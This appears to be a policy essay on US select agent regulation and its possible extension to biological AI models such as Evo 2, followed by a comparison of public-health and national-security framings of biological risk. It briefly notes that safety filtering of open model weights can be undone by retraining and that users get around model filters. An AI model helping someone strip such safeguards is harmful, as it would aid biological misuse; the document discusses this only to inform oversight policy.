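In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them, then shipped them to laboratories testing detection systems. Dead spores aren't select agents, so the shipments didn't need approval. The irradiation had repeatedly failed, and nobody had noticed for about ten years.

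*Secret U.S. Army Lab Shipped Live Anthrax to 194 Facilities Worldwide*, a post in the partisan newsletter Malone News, reports that the anthrax went to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. According to the post, more than 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Dugway was a registered laboratory, but the rules failed because a laboratory could remove material from the program's control by declaring it dead, and there was no agreed standard for proving that it was. GAO reported in 2016 that the program had identified 10 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, and that GAO's own auditors had found 11 more.

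In 2017 GAO raised a broader concern about the program's independence, because the program oversees laboratories that belong to the CDC and USDA. GAO also found that the program had not formally assessed which activities were riskiest, so it could not be sure that its inspectors were concentrating on them. The program published a joint strategic plan in November 2018. In January 2024 both agencies were still proposing to clarify the rules on inactivation (Federal Register, 2024).

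The agencies also proposed requiring anyone who discovers an unregistered agent to report it. In 2014, for instance, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health. Officials have counted at least 100 discoveries at unregistered facilities since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*.

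The select agent list covers organisms and toxins but not the equipment for working with them. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, warned of biosecurity risks in how federal agencies dispose of laboratory equipment. Agencies had sold export-controlled items to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. HHS and USDA, which run the Select Agent Program, were among the agencies GAO examined.

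### What the rules cost

The best-known study of the program's effect on science, by Dias and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They counted papers, authors and collaborations on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that isn't on the select agent list.

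After 2002, more people published more papers on both agents, and more institutions worked together. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Papers per million dollars of research funding also fell sharply, and Dias and colleagues estimated that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive.

The rules probably explain only part of that increase. Biodefense funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and some of it paid for buildings and product development, which produce few papers. *Klebsiella* research had no such rise in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding.

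President Obama's July 2010 order, reproduced in CustomsMobile's notes to the statute, cites concerns that the "cost and complexity of compliance" could discourage research. The order created Tier 1 partly so that the strictest security would apply only to the most dangerous agents.

Approval can also be slow. Of the 15 new applications the program had under review during 2024, 12 were from earlier years. It approved one that had been waiting since 2019.

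### Evo 2 under select agent rules

Evo 2 is a genome language model that the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, released with its partners in 2025. It learned to predict the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, much as a chat model learns to predict the next word. Its training set contained more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes and other genetic data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The institute shared the model's weights, code and training data. Researchers have since used Evo 2 to help design working bacteriophages.

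| Question | For a pathogen | For Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the list? | A named organism or toxin | The weights, the retrained versions or the data |
| Who registers? | The laboratory that holds it | The Arc Institute and everyone with a copy |
| What do inspectors check? | Rooms, freezers and inventories | Computer security and access logs |
| What is a transfer? | A shipment | Every download |
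| What is an incident? | A theft, loss or release | Stolen weights, or a dangerous ability that someone discovers later |

Listing Evo 2 by name would be the simplest approach, but a rule that named only the general model would miss the retrained versions that King and colleagues needed to design bacteriophages. Adding every retrained version, however, would cover a great many harmless tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 253 of the 1,196 models in its database were retrained from an earlier model, 58 of them from a single family of protein models called ESM-2.

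A regulator could use a numerical threshold instead. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 computing operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of units of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so the estimate is

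6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24,

or about 22 times the threshold. This is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does, and that computing power may matter even less for misuse. A small model trained on the right measurements of a dangerous virus could be more worrying than Evo 2 and fall far below the line.

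Registration could work for an AI model that its developer hasn't released, but not for Evo 2. In 2003 the government could ask laboratories to declare their stocks of select agents because a limited number of places had them, and growing more took skill and equipment. Evo 2 has been released, and nobody knows who has a copy. At two bytes per parameter, the model is about 80 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive.

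An inspector could check who has access to unreleased model weights and how well the developer protects them. Inventory counts, which can reveal that a laboratory is missing a vial, would not detect copied weights because the original file stays in place.

Under select agent rules, a laboratory may send an agent only to a registered recipient. Posting a model's weights online makes them available to anyone, so the same rule applied to AI models would ban the open release of any listed model. The developer could still keep the weights on its own servers and let approved users query the model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind.

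### What would carry over

Of the program's controls, user vetting would be the easiest to apply to biological AI. The program already manages access for almost 9,000 people, and a developer that hosts its own model could ask for similar checks. An FBI records search would attach a verified name to each account, though it would not show whether the user knows enough biology to misuse a model.

Most biological models don't need strict controls, so tiers would help for the same reason as in 2010. Incident reports would also be useful if regulators defined an incident as broadly as the program defines a release. A developer might have to report that a user got around a filter, even if no harm resulted. The program's restricted experiments are another useful precedent, because a regulator could require approval only for certain uses of a model, such as retraining it on data about viruses that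 infect people.

Dugway shows the risk of exempting material that is assumed to be safe. Evo 2's developers excluded certain viral and other pathogen sequences from its training data, a precaution somewhat like irradiating the spores. But Epoch AI points out that if a model's weights are public, someone can retrain it on the missing data and recover the ability. A regulator that exempted filtered models would need to test whether the filtering lasts, including by trying to undo it.

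A model's danger also depends on how someone uses it, much more than a pathogen's does. Smallpox virus is dangerous no matter who has it. But someone could use a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies either to update a vaccine or to evade it.

Even with pathogens, the program sometimes misjudges what is safe. It can exclude weakened strains from its rules, and in 2009 the University of Chicago geneticist Malcolm Casadaban died after an infection with an excluded strain of plague. An undiagnosed blood condition had made him unusually vulnerable to it. Officials are likely to misjudge new software more often than familiar bacteria.

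A list of named agents can't include one that nobody has made yet. If an AI model designed a virus that differed enough from every listed one, the laboratory that built it might not have to register.

### How many biological models have safeguards

People who favor regulation often cite a finding that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. The finding probably comes from a dataset by the research organization Epoch AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov gave slightly different figures: fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models had safeguards such as data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals or access controls. They noted that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

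In Epoch AI's larger database, which covers models released since September 2024, a similar share of models (3.2 percent) have safeguards. But more than half of those are leading general-purpose chat models, and without them the share is 1.4 percent.

| Group in the newer database | Share with documented safeguards |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| 72 notable models | 35% |
| Leading chat models | 95% |
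| All other models | 1.4% |

To build the database, Epoch AI's researchers searched for papers and used language models to sort about 34,000 candidates and extract details. They manually checked every model that appeared to have a safeguard. They did not assess whether the safeguards worked, and they had little information about what drug companies build in-house.

Nearly half of the models in the database are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules, which include most ordinary drugs, and many of these models may need no safeguards. The 1.4 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the rest of the field is reckless. The share of dangerous models that have safeguards would be more useful, but calculating it requires a way to decide which models are dangerous. Only 2.3 percent of the models had documented tests for risky abilities, so most have no published assessment of whether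 they are dangerous.

Universities built most of the models, which would make any licensing scheme harder to comply with. A doctoral student who publishes a model with a paper doesn't have the compliance department that a large AI company can afford.

### Proposals for data, models and the law

Some researchers would rather control the data than the models. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University has helped develop a framework called Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with her, describes the aim as restricting only the most dangerous functional data and keeping the rest of science open. Functional data link a genetic sequence to what it does, for example by showing how a mutation changes a virus's ability to spread.

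Restricting data on dangerous viruses fits the select agent model better than licensing software does. New functional data on these viruses come from physical experiments, often in laboratories that already have to register, so officials know where to find many of the people who produce them. If Epoch AI is right that data are the main limit on biological models, restricting a small amount could hold back the most worrying models without affecting the others. Restrictions can't do much about data that are already public, and vaccine researchers would need quick access to the restricted data.

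The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has proposed that Congress pass a law aimed at models that could help create a pathogen capable of causing a global mass-casualty event. The law could support shared standards for evaluating models. It could also extend federal oversight of dual-use research to private companies and to *in silico* research, which is done entirely on computers. The center wants the rules to be narrow enough that useful models can keep advancing rapidly.

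The government could also try to apply the 2002 act to AI models. The act lets HHS regulate the possession, use and transfer of any biological agent or toxin that it lists as a severe threat to public health, and its penalties apply to private companies as well as grantees. But the act uses the criminal-law definition of a biological agent, which covers microorganisms, infectious material and their components, not model weights. HHS could argue for a broader reading, but since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so a developer that challenged HHS in court would have a good chance of winning.

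HHS has clearer authority when someone builds what a model designed. It can add a new organism to the select agent list or a new type of work to the restricted experiments. It did both for certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, which it first listed in 2021. HHS still has to know what to prohibit, so it can use these powers to respond to a known danger but not to catch the first case.

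### The researchers' case against licensing

One objection to licensing is that the evidence is too weak to justify it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on chat models and biological tools, found that existing studies were "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and called for better experiments. A licensing office would need the evidence that the review found missing to decide which models to license, though the review isn't an argument against all regulation.

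Many protein designers also think the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. In March 2024 a group that included David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize later that year, published voluntary commitments for their field. They wrote that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. They also promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

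The costs that Dias and colleagues found strengthen the objection. Pathogen laboratories already had locked rooms and safety officers when the rules took effect, while a university computing group would start from nothing. If approvals took as long as some select agent registrations have, a model would be obsolete before it was licensed. A US licensing requirement would also not bind developers in China, which together with the United States produces most of the models in Epoch AI's database.

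The claim about evidence has weakened the most since the 2024 review, which came out before models had designed working viral genomes and before AI companies tightened their safeguards. The claim is better supported for chat models, given the results of the 2025 novice trial. The objections about cost and open science are as strong as they were. They are good reasons to require licenses for very few models, but weaker reasons to require none, because a rule that covered a handful of models would leave nearly all the researchers who object to it unaffected.

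### From lists to outcomes

The government has already moved away from lists in its rules for laboratory research. On July 20, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy that replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research and their predecessors. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the work.

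The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work with any biological agent falls under the ban if it could cause serious harm to society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
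- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Researchers must state in writing whether a proposed project meets the definition. If it might, a review group at their institution assesses the risks, and an independent federal body then decides whether to recommend funding, ideally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work isn't covered. Violators can lose their current funding and their eligibility for future funding, as under NSTM-6.

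Rules based on outcomes cover organisms that aren't on any list, including ones designed by an AI model, but they make it less certain which research is regulated. Under a list, most biologists could easily see that the rules didn't apply to them. Now institutions have to assess every life-science project that receives federal funding. Mondaq's legal analysis warns that institutions will need defensible ways to distinguish a substantial risk of a prohibited outcome from a potential for one. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and reasonable experts will disagree about which outcomes meet that standard.

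The policy mostly doesn't cover AI models. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a federal list of concern is involved. If a scientist used Evo 2 to design a virus with a new host range, the policy would apply only when she proposed to make it. This is a sensible limit for most research, since most designs fail. But a good enough design file could itself be dangerous, and the policy elsewhere includes an "information hazard" among the harms that matter.

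The policy has little force over private research. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and the White House acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law. The select agent rules remain in force, so everyone must still follow rules based on a list of agents, and those who want federal money must also follow a policy based on research outcomes.

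A regulator of AI models could use the seven outcomes as a list of abilities to test for, and require licenses only for the few models that give substantial help in reaching any of them. It would then not need to name Evo 2 or guess how much computing power is dangerous. No single agency has all the specialists these tests would need, but the Select Agent Program offers a precedent for sharing the work. In 2024 the CDC and USDA jointly oversaw 50 of the 230 registered entities, with one lead agency as the main contact for each of the 50. CAISI could similarly test the models while the CDC, which has two decades of experience with registration and inspections, oversaw the people who hold them.

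## Public health or national security: two ways to present the risk

Some people present AI-enabled biological risk as a threat to national security, and others as one more reason to prepare for epidemics. The choice affects who receives funding, how much information stays secret and whether the public cooperates. If Congress passed a licensing law for biological AI models, for example, the reasons members gave for supporting it would influence which agency administered it.

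### What securitization means

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, someone with standing, such as a president, tells an audience that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The audience might be Congress, a profession or the public. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, compulsion or limits on civil liberties. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only an attempt, which they call a securitizing move.

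Under the theory, a problem can be "securitized" whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where people can argue about costs, but they accepted that some emergencies justify exceptions.

By this definition, AI-enabled biological risk is only partly securitized. The language is strong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Panjabi. President Trump and the heads of large AI companies have since signed an accord on controlling risks that include biosecurity. But the accord is voluntary, and Panjabi points out that it mostly lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. The strictest new rule, NSTM-6, is a condition on research grants, a normal tool of government.

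A public-health framing treats a designed pathogen as one of several possible causes of an outbreak. Officials try to prevent infections, detect outbreaks early, care for the sick and share data openly. Most of that work is the same whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker.

### The case for presenting it as a health problem

Supporters of the health framing make four claims, and some are stronger than others.

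The best-supported argument for presenting the risk as a public health problem is that the same preparations help against natural disease. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a bioengineer, argues that AI tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent a virus from scratch. If so, the most important defense is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses that scientists already know. Hospital beds, respirators and BARDA's broad-spectrum antivirals all contribute to that ability.

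Preparations for natural outbreaks and for attacks only partly overlap. Coller, in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, notes that the international goal of having a vaccine within 100 days assumes a natural pathogen that emerges from animals in one place. After an attack, the first sign may be patients falling ill, perhaps in several cities, so scientists would start work on a vaccine later. Synthesis screening and forensic work, meanwhile, do little against natural epidemics.

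Another claim is that countries cooperate more readily on health than on national security. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006), in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, explain that this is because global health aims to help people everywhere, while national security protects a single state. Cooperation is important against AI-enabled attacks, since RAND (2026) finds that several of its nine proposed measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

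Countries quarrel about health as well as security. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 influenza because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Rivals sometimes cooperate on security because they fear the same thing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a dialogue with China on AI-enabled biotechnology, modeled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism. Presenting the risk as a health problem probably helps with sharing samples and data, but it is not obviously better for negotiating limits on dangerous research.

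Supporters of the public health framing also expect less secrecy. They are right about disease data, which are of little use to doctors if officials classify them. Feldbaum and colleagues describe countries that treated HIV rates in their armies as military secrets, which made it harder to run prevention programs for soldiers and the civilians around them. But other information, such as a detailed list of a model's most dangerous biological answers, has to stay secret even if a health agency holds it.

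The weakest claim is that health work gives other countries less reason to race. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran much of its enormous biological weapons program through an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) observes that a country can conceal weapons development inside research that looks legitimate. A suspicious government will therefore discount a health label unless it can check the work. Civilian offices have an advantage here only because they can publish more and admit more visitors.

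### What a security framing adds

The usual argument for security language is that it brings money and attention. Feldbaum and colleagues conclude that it brought both to HIV/AIDS. US biodefense also grew quickly after the anthrax letters made the danger of an attack hard to dismiss.

The offices' budgets complicate this argument. CWMD was named for weapons of mass destruction, but its last full budget was less than a seventh of what ASPR, a health agency, had for its main programs. More than a quarter of that ASPR money, though, was for Project BioShield, which buys products to counter deliberate threats. Congress has provided the most money when a health department spends it for a security reason.

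A better argument for the security framing is that intent matters to prevention. An attacker, unlike a virus, may learn about defenses and change plans. RAND therefore recommends different defenses against different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or training. A state or a well-funded group can work around such barriers, so it may be better to raise the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught.

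Intent is also sometimes the only difference between research and misuse. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts. According to Panjabi, one user was a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals and causes illness beyond the lungs and airways. A public health laboratory might ask similar questions to prepare for a pandemic. War on the Rocks reports that the users in these cases had hidden their countries, a reason for suspicion unrelated to biology. Investigators and intelligence analysts know how to weigh such signs, unlike most epidemiologists.

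Public health has also become politically divisive since the COVID-19 pandemic, so calling a proposal a health measure no longer makes it sound neutral. HHS wound down BARDA's mRNA projects over the objections of prominent vaccine specialists. Coller, an RNA biologist, responded to the new threats by holding a symposium on mRNA and national security with former defense officials. He now wants a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed with "the scope and budget of a national defense measure". It would develop vaccines, antibodies and tests, but he presents it as defense, which may make people who distrust health officials more willing to consider it.

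### The smallpox vaccinations of 2003

The United States has already tried to run a health program for a security reason. On December 13, 2002, President Bush announced that the government would vaccinate health workers against smallpox in case a terrorist or hostile state released the virus. Smallpox no longer occurred naturally, so the vaccinations had no other benefit. Government Executive's *Smallpox immunization program stalls* (2003) reports that the campaign started with a televised address, support from leaders of both parties and the President's own vaccination.

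| Measure | People |
|---|---|
| Vaccinations that the CDC's advisers first proposed, June 2002 | Up to 20,000 |
| Civilian target for the first 30 days | 500,000 |
| Additional civilians planned for the second stage | Up to 10 million |
| Civilians vaccinated after ten weeks | 31,297 |
| Civilians vaccinated by August 2003 | About 38,000 |
| Military personnel vaccinated by August 2003 | More than 450,000 |

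The targets and the ten-week count come from GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). The campaign had reached about 6 percent of its first target after ten weeks and, based on figures from PBS (2003), less than 8 percent by August. The military reached at least 90 percent of its own target of 500,000 because the Pentagon could order its personnel to take the vaccine, whereas health workers could refuse. In the terms of securitization theory, health workers were the audience for the claim, and they didn't accept it.

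The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* reports that many health workers had supported a limited program in 2002, but officials never properly explained why smallpox was the priority or why so many people needed to be vaccinated. Officials said repeatedly that an attack wasn't imminent, yet they pressed states to vaccinate as fast as possible. The figure of 500,000 people came partly from a rough calculation that each of about 5,100 hospitals would vaccinate about 100.

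The likelihood of an attack was exactly what a nurse needed to know. Suppose the vaccine kills 1 in a million people who get it for the first time, roughly the historical rate. Suppose also that an attack would give an unvaccinated nurse a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching smallpox, which kills about 30 percent of its victims. Vaccination in advance then reduces her risk of death only if the probability of an attack, *P*, satisfies

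*P* × 0.001 × 0.3 > 0.000001,

or *P* greater than about 1 in 300. The vaccine also works in most people within three days of exposure. If vaccination after an attack would prevent 90 percent of those deaths anyway, *P* has to exceed 1 in 30. A nurse who thought an attack was a 1 in 100 possibility could sensibly decline, while one who had seen alarming intelligence could sensibly accept. The government either had no such intelligence or didn't share it.

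Officials also made the decision harder in other ways. Legal protection for the hospitals and staff who gave the vaccine took effect on January 24, 2003, the day vaccinations began. HHS did not propose compensation for people injured by the vaccine until March 6, six weeks later, according to the National Academies. Some recipients then developed heart inflammation, and others had fatal heart attacks, though it was unclear whether the vaccine had caused the attacks. Many people had assumed that the campaign was connected to the Iraq war, which began on March 19. When major combat ended without a smallpox attack, volunteers nearly stopped coming. The CDC later said that 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough.

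The campaign also took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 79 percent of local health agencies said smallpox activities had harmed their other bioterrorism preparations. Some delayed childhood immunizations or cancelled family planning clinics. One county was fighting a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time.

Critics disagreed about whom to blame. William Bicknell, a physician who favored vaccination, pointed out that HHS and the White House had taken over planning from the CDC and its advisers, then asked them to carry out a plan they had argued against (Relias Media's *Wise or ill-advised?*). Brian Strom, who chaired the Institute of Medicine committee, thought the goal should have been general preparedness instead of a target number of vaccinations.

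The security framing was only one cause of the smallpox campaign's problems. Fear of side effects and the lack of compensation would have hurt any campaign against a disease that wasn't circulating. The government also ran into trouble with an ordinary health program in 1976, when it vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Reviewers criticized that program for not scheduling points at which officials would reconsider their assumptions. The smallpox campaign repeated this mistake, and the security framing made it worse because outsiders couldn't see the intelligence and so couldn't tell when the reasons for the campaign had changed.

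### HIV/AIDS as a security issue

In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed HIV/AIDS, and in July it passed Resolution 1308 on the disease and peacekeeping. Supporters argued that AIDS would weaken armies, spread through peacekeeping missions and destabilize states.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe acknowledged that security language could raise awareness of a neglected disease and bring resources to it, but he made two main arguments against using it. First, it moves the response from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. Second, it brings in what he calls a "threat-defense" logic. Under this logic, governments help other countries only as far as their own interests require and may treat soldiers and elites first, and people with the virus come to look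 like the threat. Elbe concluded that securitization theory can't settle the dilemma, but he hoped that people who knew about these dangers would at least use security language in ways that reduced them.

Some of the security claims were weak. UNAIDS, the UN program on HIV/AIDS, estimated in 1998 that soldiers generally had two to five times the civilian rate of sexually transmitted diseases. Later estimates for HIV put the military rate at about the civilian one or slightly above it, according to Feldbaum and colleagues. They also cite a projection that moderate to severe epidemics in Russia, India and China could produce 193 to 259 million new cases by 2025. Fewer than 100 million people worldwide have caught HIV since the epidemic began. Better treatment and prevention explain part of the gap, and the projection described bad scenarios. But it drew attention to three large nuclear powers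 when most of the deaths were in Africa.

HIV/AIDS funding was not clearly driven by the security argument. The largest new program was the US emergency plan for AIDS relief, which President Bush called a work of mercy and for which he requested $15 billion over five years in January 2003. Twelve of its original 15 focus countries were in Africa, and Russia, India and China were not on the list. Rushton doubts that the UN system ever came to treat HIV/AIDS mainly as a security issue. If he is right, critics of securitization have probably overestimated its harms, and supporters its benefits.

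In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark discuss reserving the security label for fast-spreading pathogens, because the label may lead governments to suspend ordinary rights. A pandemic virus would be a better candidate for the label than HIV, which spreads slowly and can be a lifelong condition. A released pathogen that spread like influenza would meet the standard, but governments can use ordinary laws to deal with the possibility that an AI model might one day help someone make it.

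### Deterrence, vaccines or triggers

Most participants in the 2026 debate combine the two framings in some way. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and her colleagues propose "deterrence by resilience", which aims to make attackers less confident that a biological attack would succeed, spread or give them a strategic advantage. The government would do this by improving prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and recovery together. The same measures would limit the harm from natural outbreaks and accidents, which can't be deterred.

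A simple model helps to show whom this would deter. Suppose an attacker will go ahead only if

*p* × *B* > *C* + *q* × *S*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit the attacker expects from success, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of getting caught and *S* the cost of the punishment. With invented values of *p* = 0.2, *B* = 100, *C* = 5, *q* = 0.3 and *S* = 40, the left side is 20 and the right side is 17, so the attack is worth attempting. If good hospitals and vaccines cut *B* by a quarter, the left side falls to 15 and the attack no longer makes sense.

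For a member of a doomsday cult who doesn't care about punishment, *S* is zero. The right side is then only 5, so resilience would have to cut the benefit by more than 75 percent to deter him. Resilience would still save lives after his attack, but measures that reduce *p*, such as screening DNA orders, would be more useful against him. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include these measures too. They describe older approaches to deterrence, by denial and by punishment, as increasingly insufficient. But making an attack less rewarding is very close to what strategists have long called denial, so the new name describes a combination of policies more than a new mechanism.

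Robert Kadlec puts more weight on punishment. He led ASPR during President Trump's first term and now runs nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defense policy at the Pentagon. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) quotes his warning that people who use biological weapons "will regret their choice". His approach combines capability, credibility, communication and commitment. The Pentagon would prepare troops to keep fighting through an attack, work with other countries to secure dangerous expertise and data, and use AI to identify attackers.

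Kadlec's threat of retaliation depends on correctly identifying the attacker. Designed genomes may be harder to trace, and punishing the wrong country could start a war. The threat is most plausible against a government, which has territory and leaders to lose. It does not prevent accidents, and a leader who has promised retaliation may find it harder to wait while scientists determine whether an outbreak was deliberate.

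Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins scholar who long argued for DNA screening, comes closest to presenting the risk as a public health problem. 王 reports that she considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for the next pandemic, whether natural or man-made. An advantage of her position is that people can support it without agreeing on how likely an attack is. But it would leave the country relying heavily on treating people after they fall ill, although she also supports prevention.

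Panjabi, who led biosecurity at the White House under President Biden, focuses more on when officials should act. In 2023, H5N1 infected a Cambodian man and killed his daughter, and the national security adviser asked whether to tell the President at once. Panjabi advised him to wait. Officials had agreed in advance to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

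He wants similar triggers for AI and has proposed three:

| Sign of danger | Action he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| AI helps someone without advanced training solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design software |
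| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

But the government would need some of these actions already in place to notice the signs. Without tracing tools, for example, a supplier may not know that AI generated a sequence. His proposals therefore work better as things to start now than as responses to wait for. The principle behind them is still sound, and one university health system applied it in 2003 with a clearer policy than the federal one. It declined to vaccinate its staff against smallpox but decided to start if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government reported a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside its two approved stores.

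Mauroni thinks many participants exaggerate the danger. In his September 2026 essay, he accuses some officials of inflating biological threats to establish their own importance, and some think tanks of doing it to attract funding. He also complains that many of the resulting "new" ideas ignore what the government already does. In his November essay, he proposes the word "biopreparedness" for all of this work, because "biodefense" is a military term that people mostly use for medicines and disease surveillance. He has a point about incentives, which also apply to AI companies and safety researchers. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove a claim false, and the bacteriophage experiments are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's funding appeal.

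### Which department each framing favors

The framing a group adopts points it toward a different part of the government.

| Main concern | Likely partner | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Illness and death from any outbreak | HHS | Little ability to investigate people; exposed to disputes over vaccines |
| Individuals or groups planning an attack in the United States | DHS, with the FBI | More secrecy; the biological work is now scattered |
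| A foreign government's weapons program | Pentagon | Troops come first; other countries may suspect weapons research |

If a company discovers that its model can help a user make a virus escape a vaccine, it should want HHS to know, whatever the user intended. If the same company finds a user who hides his location and keeps asking how to spread a toxin, law enforcement is a better first contact. Rewording a proposal without changing its content is unlikely to work for long, because each department will judge the proposal against its own responsibilities.

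DHS falls between the other two because it has a security mission but no weapons mission, and some of its work, including the exercises it runs through BioWatch, helps in any emergency. That makes it the natural partner for a group that accepts the argument about intent but doesn't want to strengthen the military's role.

The Pentagon has also been addressing natural disease. The Army's new biodefense strategy covers pandemics and laboratory accidents as well as weapons, because an outbreak could keep soldiers from deploying. Mauroni doubts that Army leaders will invest much in it. The more serious problem for an outside partner is that the Army's mission is to keep forces ready to fight, which leads directly to Elbe's concern about who receives help first.

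### Whether a mixed framing holds together

A mixed framing works well for spending proposals. A respirator or a spare hospital bed is useful in any outbreak, so supporters can cite the threat of attack to some lawmakers and influenza to others without contradicting themselves. A useful test for each measure is whether it would be worth the cost if nobody ever attacked. Better hospitals would be, so a group can argue for them without making any claim about terrorists.

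Smallpox vaccination can't be justified on public health grounds alone, and DNA screening mostly can't either. Such measures need a security justification, and the smallpox campaign suggests that this should include an honest public estimate of the threat, even a rough one, and a date for reconsidering it. People need less persuasion to accept screening than they did to accept vaccination, because screening involves some paperwork and delay rather than a medical risk.

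The two framings conflict more seriously over secrecy and who speaks for the government. The Institute of Medicine called the smallpox program a case study in blending public health with national security. It found that the CDC couldn't speak with its usual authority, presumably because senior executive branch officials restricted the agency. It recommended finding a way to balance scientific evidence against security needs while protecting the CDC's voice.

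The agreement that moves NIH money to the Pentagon has a similar problem. Mauroni reports that a senior NIH official didn't want the agency to appear to do biodefense research, an explanation Mauroni finds ludicrous. Letting the Pentagon manage the work may protect NIH's image as a health agency, but it makes research on influenza look more military.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that DHS, the Pentagon and HHS jointly oversee the protection of the biotechnology industry as critical infrastructure, and that a new HHS biosecurity team coordinate across the government. This is a sensible way to spread the work, but the three lead agencies could give different accounts of an outbreak whose cause nobody knows yet. The departments would have to agree beforehand that health officials explain the medical risk to the public while investigators look for a culprit, and the White House would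 have to keep to that agreement under pressure.
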